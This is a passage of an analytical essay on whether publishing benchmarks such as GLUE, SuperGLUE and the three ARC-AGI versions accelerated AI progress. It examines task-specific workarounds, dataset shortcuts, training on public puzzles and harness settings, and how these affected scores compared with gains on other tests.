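GLUE contributed a single score, a public ranking and private answers for some of the tests, but almost no new data. Wang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to encourage models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks. They included tasks with few training examples, such as RTE with 2,500, because they expected that separate models trained from scratch for each task would eventually fall behind. Pretrained models did gain most on such tasks.

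The GLUE leaderboard probably helped the field settle on pretraining sooner. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general benchmarks, describes GLUE as the accepted way to evaluate general-purpose models of sentences. Before GLUE, rival developers might have reported results on different tasks. Because GLUE scored models on the same tasks, everyone could see BERT's lead of nearly 8 points over GPT, and a team that ignored pretraining could see how far behind it was.

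Devlin and colleagues, who designed BERT, had some of the same aims. They wanted one pretrained model to replace designs built for particular tasks, and they made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT so that the two could be compared. But they argued mainly that GPT was limited because it could use only the words to the left of the one it was processing. That limit would have been worth fixing without GLUE, because it hurt performance even more on reading tests such as SQuAD. In their experiments, a left-to-right model scored 77.8 on SQuAD, while one that could use the words on both sides scored 87.9.

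BERT's developers did design one part of its pretraining with benchmark-like tasks in mind. They trained BERT to predict whether one sentence followed another in a document, because question answering and inference both depend on how two pieces of text relate. Removing this training task lowered BERT's score on QNLI from 88.4 to 84.9. But RoBERTa's developers later found that, with a different input format, leaving it out did no harm and sometimes helped slightly, so the part of BERT most clearly aimed at these tasks turned out to be unnecessary.

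OpenAI's next paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2. It suggests that training on one task at a time is a major reason systems generalize poorly, and it names GLUE as one of several new benchmarks that begin to study the problem. Another was decaNLP, which turned ten tasks into question answering. Interest in general models therefore extended beyond GLUE, and something else might have taken its place if it had not been released.

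The most likely alternative to GLUE was SentEval, an earlier collection of tasks, and it could have pushed research in another direction. SentEval accepted only systems that turn each sentence into a list of numbers separately, while GLUE also allowed systems like BERT, which read both sentences in a pair together. If SentEval had become the standard, researchers might have taken longer to adopt pretrained models like BERT, although these models' SQuAD scores would still have been hard to ignore.

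### Tuning to GLUE's tasks

By 2019, leading teams were adapting their systems to individual GLUE tasks. *RoBERTa* discloses these adaptations more fully than most papers do, so we can estimate how much they added. The GLUE average rose from 80.5 with BERT to 88.5 with RoBERTa, and two workarounds account for about 3 of those 8 points.

The first was on QNLI, where a system has to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The top teams gathered the candidate sentences for each question and picked the best, which is much easier. RoBERTa scored 94.7 on practice questions without this method and 98.9 on the test with it. QNLI makes up a ninth of the GLUE average, so the difference adds about 0.5 points to that average. Part of the difference may come from combining several models for the test.

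The second was on WNLI, the pronoun task with the councilmen. For over a year, nobody beat the 65.1% that a system gets by always giving the more common answer. Then teams reformatted the task, trained models to rank the possible meanings of the pronoun, and reached about 90%. RoBERTa scored 89.0%, which made its GLUE average 2.7 points higher than a score of 65.1% would have.

Without these workarounds, RoBERTa would have averaged about 85.4, below the human baseline of 87.1. T5 would also have fallen short in October 2019, with an average of 87.0, if it had guessed on WNLI. So when systems passed the human baseline on GLUE depended on how researchers handled one or two tasks.

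It would be wrong to call all of that fitting, however.

Questions in WNLI's development set often reused a training sentence with the opposite answer, so a model that memorised the training set could do worse than chance. SuperGLUE's reformatted pronoun task does not have this flaw, which let its scores reflect real progress. T5 scored 93.8% on it, compared with 64.3% for BERT.

A third technique was to fine-tune a model on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, before fine-tuning it on a small task of the same type. When Wang and colleagues tested this while building SuperGLUE, it raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 71.6% to 79.0%. Together with a similar step for one other task, it raised the SuperGLUE average from 69.0 to 71.5. The model's score also rose from 23 to 38 on a separate set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test grammar, logic and common sense. The model had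 probably learned something about inference, since practice on a particular test wouldn't have helped with those pairs.

### Shortcuts in the data

High scores can also come from clues that have little to do with understanding. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. For a question about a quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added a sentence about a different quarterback who wore number 37 in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentences didn't change the correct answers and rarely confused people, but the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

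The systems had evidently learned to look for a sentence that resembled the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that models trained on similar distractions are no longer easily fooled, so this weakness came partly from a gap in the training data. They built SQuAD 2.0 in response to such findings.

In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found another kind of clue in the wording of inference datasets. In an inference task, a system sees a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The task should be impossible without the premise, but when the researchers hid it, a simple classifier still got 67% right on SNLI, a large inference dataset, and 53% on MNLI, where guessing would give about a third. Workers asked to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody" or "never", which helped the classifier guess the answer.

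HANS, a 2019 test by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, checks whether a model answers that one sentence follows from another just because the words of the second all appear in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got about 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, it got less than 20% right, when guessing would give 50%, because it almost always answered that the second sentence followed if its words appeared in the first.

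These studies show that the scores overstated how well the systems understood language. They are weaker evidence that the gains of 2018 and 2019 were false, because older systems could use the same clues. On MNLI, for example, both BERT and the older systems that scored 80% had access to the clues in the hypothesis, so those clues can't easily explain why BERT did better.

### What later models showed about the ability

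The expert-written pairs are a better check on the gains because nobody was competing on them. When Wang and colleagues hid the premise, as Gururangan's group had done, classifiers did no better than chance on these pairs. Scores on them range from 0, the level of guessing, to 100, and people averaged 80.

In April 2018, the best baseline scores were 28 on the expert-written pairs and 70.0 on GLUE, from two different models. By July 2019, the best scores had risen to 42 and 88.4. Systems had closed the whole gap to the human baseline on GLUE, but only about 27% of the gap on the pairs. The comparison is a little unfair because language researchers set the human scores on the pairs, while non-experts set GLUE's human baseline. Even so, the ability had improved much less than the GLUE scores suggested.

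Performance on the pairs kept improving after GLUE stopped being very useful for ranking systems. SuperGLUE kept the pairs in a slightly simpler form, on which BERT scored 38 at best and people scored 77. The public leaderboard later listed T5 at about 66 and DeBERTa at about 67. If the early gains had come mostly from tricks specific to GLUE, progress on the pairs should have stalled once GLUE was no longer very useful.

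In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning, giving it 32 solved examples of each task in its prompt. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, about the same as a fully fine-tuned BERT, so it had learned much of what SuperGLUE measures from ordinary text. But some of the success on SuperGLUE did depend on training for its tasks. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, while fine-tuned models scored 70% or more.

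Pengcheng He and colleagues, who developed DeBERTa, called their result a milestone but wrote that the model had by no means reached human-level understanding, since people can learn a new task from few or no examples.

### Why SuperGLUE didn't last longer

Wang and colleagues expected the gaps between BERT and people on SuperGLUE to be hard to close, but T5 came within a point of the human baseline five months later. Their choice of tasks helps explain this.

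SuperGLUE's creators asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and ran BERT on those that met their criteria. They dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without special training. Because they filtered whole tasks instead of single questions, this caused less regression to the mean than the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam. But BERT was seven months old by then, and better systems existed. On COPA, a cause-and-effect task, the best published result was already 84.4%, while their strongest version of BERT scored 73.8%, so some of the progress that seemed to follow the release had happened before it.

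The other criteria also made SuperGLUE easier for the next generation of models. Every task had to have public training data, a simple format and an automatic score, and most college-educated English speakers had to be able to solve it. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark that many teams will use, but they also let developers apply the GLUE method almost unchanged, with a larger model and more text.

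Progress then slowed as scores neared the human baseline. In log-odds, the best score rose by 1.2 between the benchmark's release and T5, but by only 0.1 over the next 14 months, until DeBERTa passed the baseline. The benchmark lasted almost 20 months by that definition, but most of its room for improvement was gone after five months.

### Scores, language ability and general capability

The releases very likely made scores on these benchmarks rise faster. SQuAD's training questions made quick gains possible, and progress on SQuAD 2.0 was unusually fast even without BERT. Teams also found workarounds for GLUE that they would otherwise have had no reason to look for, and these account for about 3 of the 8 points by which RoBERTa beat BERT.

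These benchmarks probably did speed progress in language ability, but by much less than the surge might suggest. Pretraining explains most of the improvement, and it was already working before GLUE came out. Of the three, SQuAD most plausibly sped up an ability, because it supplied data that reading systems lacked. GLUE may have brought forward the switch to pretraining by some months, but a delay of years without it seems unlikely, because ELMo, SQuAD and several rival benchmarks were already available.

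The history fits GLUE having a small effect on general capability, or none, better than a large one. The argument for a large effect is that GLUE steered researchers toward general-purpose models, which later became the basis for systems like GPT-3. That is plausible, and it would matter more than any of the scores, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI had started on GPT before GLUE could have influenced it, and larger models and more text also improved results on tests outside GLUE.

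## The ARC-AGI benchmarks from 2019 to 2026

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released the first version in November 2019, and a leading language model still scored only 5% on it in 2024. By contrast, systems passed the human baseline on GLUE about 15 months after its release. Models improved much faster on the later versions of ARC-AGI, released in March 2025 and March 2026. Because the three versions share one idea but came out at different times, comparing them offers some hints about when releasing a benchmark affects progress.

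### The puzzles and the hidden test sets

In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A single rule, such as "fill each closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help much.

Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on version 1's private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the series, built version 2 partly because brute-force search through possible rules could solve many of the original puzzles. It also suspected that version 1's test sets differed in difficulty. Version 2 keeps the format but combines rules in more complicated ways, and at least two untrained people solved each of its puzzles.

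ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of puzzles, which it has to send to the companies that run the models. It tests contest entries offline on a fully private set. Developers can still practise on the public puzzles, which anyone can download, or on imitations.

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with simple games with no stated rules or goal. At each step, the system sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. Its score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than that level's median. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

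The table shows the main scores, mostly from ARC Prize's reports and *Results* page. On version 3, the standard setup is the same for every company, while the adapted setup uses memory features that each company designed for its own models. The standard-setup scores for the last two models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, standard | Version 3, adapted |
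|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – | – |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% | – | – | – |
| o3 | May 2025 | – | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | – | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
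| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Language models scored at or near zero when each version came out, which rules out a before-and-after comparison.

### Why version 1 took so long

The delay on version 1 is good evidence that releasing a benchmark isn't enough to produce fast progress. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that language models took four years to go from 0% to 5%. The benchmark had some publicity during that time, including a public contest in 2020 with $20,000 in prizes. But the leading companies had little reason to work on coloured grids, and making language models larger barely helped.

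Programs built specifically for the puzzles did better. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The record had reached 33% by the start of the 2024 contest, which offered $1.1 million in prizes. Five months later it was 55.5%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). In log-odds, the record rose by 0.7 in the four years before that contest and by 0.9 during it.

This is the best evidence from version 1 that targeting the benchmark sped up progress on it, and it came more than four years after the release. The prize money and publicity probably caused much of the improvement, but contestants in 2024 also had far better open language models than were available in 2020, and tools that could generate almost unlimited synthetic puzzles for practice.

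In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on version 1's public training puzzles, which may explain some of the jump. But that training probably doesn't explain all of it, because contestants had been training systems on the same puzzles for years.

Reasoning models are a better explanation, but the first ones didn't do especially well. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 21% on the public puzzles in September 2024, roughly the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. But o1's accuracy rose as it used more computing power on each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, and o3 used a great deal.

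The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on version 1 at its medium setting. It was a different model from the preview and used less computing power, so the drop from 75.7% doesn't measure how much puzzle practice had helped. The released model's score was still ten times GPT-4o's. The same model was also useful for mathematics, science and programming, so OpenAI would have had good reason to build it even if ARC-AGI had never existed.

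### Practice for version 2

Scores on version 2 rose quickly from the start. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for o3 two months after the benchmark's release, and by December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026. The log-odds rose by about 5 a year in both periods between these three scores, roughly twice the pace that Ho and colleagues' estimates imply for a benchmark with a steepness of 4.

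By then, developers were clearly training models on this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize's testers give models the grids as numbers that stand for colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's own analysis, reports that some models used the correct colours without being told which number stood for which. They must have seen ARC puzzles, or discussions of them, in training. This doesn't show that they had seen the hidden puzzles, or how many points the exposure added to their scores.

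The contests show how far teams can get by targeting a benchmark directly. In 2025, the team NVARC won with 24%, using a model trained on synthetic puzzles. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, under rules that require the system to run offline. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered the two 2026 contests, compared with 1,455 in 2025. The open models that contestants build on had also improved, so the extra effort can't explain the whole rise in the winning score.

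Systems with no general ability can also get respectable scores. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small model, trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, that solved 44% of version 1's public test puzzles but scored only 7% on version 2. But Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on version 2's contest leaderboard, close to Claude Opus 4.5's score about a year earlier. A model that small can't hold a conversation or write useful software. A rise from 3% to 36% on version 2 could therefore reflect only skill at grid puzzles, although the leading models have many other abilities.

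### One model, two scores on version 3

It is unclear which date should count as the release of version 3. ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026, but in August 2025 it had already published lessons from the first 30 days of a preview. By November 2025, five AI companies were sponsoring version 3's development. Developers therefore had eight months to study the format before the launch, yet The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% on launch day. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% more than 13 months after the preview began and a little over five months after the launch.

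Part of the problem at launch was how ARC Prize ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long.

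OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old messages instead of losing them. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text as before. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without such features. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with them and 70.3% without, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with them and 49.8% without.

The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra measures how much its score depends on those memory features. It doesn't measure learning, because the model's weights are identical in both tests. It also isn't good evidence that OpenAI prepared the model specially for ARC-AGI, because the company already used the same features in ChatGPT and its coding tool. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but sees "a potential parity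 issue" when companies use different ones.

In this case, the release affected only scores. OpenAI looked into the settings because its models had done badly on a public leaderboard, and the higher scores that followed required no new ability.

The standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after every move, whereas people remember theirs, so it would also be a mistake to treat 70.3% as the model's true ability and dismiss the other 30 points. The setup can also produce odd results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, possibly because it then wrote more of its thinking in the notes, which the setup keeps. With its memory features on, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort.

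For the same reason, Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup doesn't show that it is better at the games, since it may just write better notes. With each company's own features on, Fable 5.2 trails by about two points. ARC Prize also changed the standard setup around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. It rewrote the default prompt to invite models to carry information forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the later rise in scores could come from that change.

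Other setups are much more specialised. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games with no change to their weights. The researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result, which inflates the total slightly. Scores on public games may also be poor predictors of scores on hidden ones. An earlier specialised setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

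### The same models on other tests

If ARC-AGI scores rose mostly because developers targeted the benchmarks, the same models should have gained less on unrelated tests. The table compares pairs of older and newer models. The mathematics scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the computer-use scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the cybersecurity scores from Willison.

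| Models | Test | Scores | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI version 1 | 5% to 75.7% | 4.1 |
| | GPQA Diamond (science), corrected for guessing | 49% to 87.7% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | ARC-AGI version 2 | 37.6% to 89.2% | 2.6 |
| | FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest problems) | Below 10% to 88% | Over 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI version 3, standard setup | 7.8% to 62.7% | 3.0 |
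| | OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% to 72.6% | 0.3 |
| | ExploitGym (cybersecurity) | 30.3% to 42.4% | 0.5 |

The large gain on science questions suggests that o3 was a much better model in general. Its gain on the version 1 puzzles was larger still. Some of the difference could be due to training on the public puzzles, or to puzzle scores rising faster than science scores as models improve.

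The Claude models gained more on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that has nothing to do with coloured grids, than they did on version 2. Faulty problems might have lowered the older model's FrontierMath score, but even if its true score was 20%, the gain would be 3.4. This is fairly good evidence that general progress can explain most of the rise on version 2 over those months, though it isn't conclusive, because developers also work hard on mathematics.

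The improvement between the two OpenAI models was six to nine times as large on version 3 as on the other two tests. Training on similar games is an obvious possible reason. Anthropic's models also improved suddenly on version 3, from 1.5% with Opus 4.8 to 30.2% with Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. It notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the gain and that independent tests found smaller improvements elsewhere.

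But version 3 scores may also exaggerate ordinary progress. ARC Prize found that models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people do. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore raise scores on many games from almost nothing to nearly full marks. Scores on other tests also rose more than those on the two in the table. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and GPT-6 Astra 98%, a gain of 2.8 log-odds, compared with about 6 between the same two models on version 3. Targeting probably contributed to the surge, but these figures can't show how much.

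### Whether a general system should need time

Some sceptics of language models argue that the time since a benchmark's release shouldn't matter. In their view, a model that can handle new problems should do well on a benchmark it has never seen, and one that developers must first train on that kind of problem lacks the general ability the benchmark was meant to test. Others reply that designers chose the version 2 puzzles because models failed them, so early failures are weak evidence about the models' wider abilities.

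The sceptics are right that a score gives the cleanest evidence of general ability when developers finished the model before the test's format became public. o3 did well on version 1 but badly on version 2. Models that had nearly mastered version 2 then scored below 1% on version 3. What they had learned from the grid puzzles wasn't enough to play an unfamiliar game under the standard setup.

However, a low first score doesn't prove that the ability is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol almost tripled its score on the public games once it could keep its reasoning. People also bring experience that models may lack, such as having played other video games. A later high score could come from training for the test or from a better general model released in the meantime. Both can happen in the time after a benchmark's release, so the argument can't establish how much the release contributed.

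ARC Prize sees its benchmarks as a way to steer research. *ARC-AGI-2* credits the 2024 contest with encouraging researchers to explore new methods and publish them. The foundation calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization, but doesn't claim that the model is AGI (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

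OpenAI went further and declared the start of the AGI era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but said the key question was how robust its ability is. He expected it to have many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. The benchmark contains no such tasks, so its results can't show whether he is right.

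### What the releases probably sped up

Releasing versions 2 and 3 very likely made scores on them rise faster. Contestants built systems only for these tests, developers' models had learned the puzzles' colour code, and a low score led OpenAI to find better settings. Version 1's release, however, had little effect on language models for its first four years, until a large prize, more attention and better general models arrived. Publicity and timing therefore seem to matter at least as much as publication.

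The effect on the ability to work out unfamiliar rules is probably positive but smaller. Scores rose on hidden puzzles as well as public ones, so systems did more than memorize answers, and the contests produced open methods that other researchers can use. But success on one version didn't carry over well to the next, and tiny puzzle-solving models show that some of the skill is narrow. Version 4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, will again show how models do on something new, though it will test invention and may simply be harder.

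There is little evidence that the series sped up general capability. Reasoning models were already improving at mathematics and programming when o3's score on version 1 jumped, and companies had much stronger commercial reasons to build them than scoring well on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI may have drawn some researchers toward systems that check and revise their own answers, but companies also needed such systems for writing software. A convincing case for a large effect would need evidence that a company adopted a general training method because of ARC-AGI, and none has come to light.
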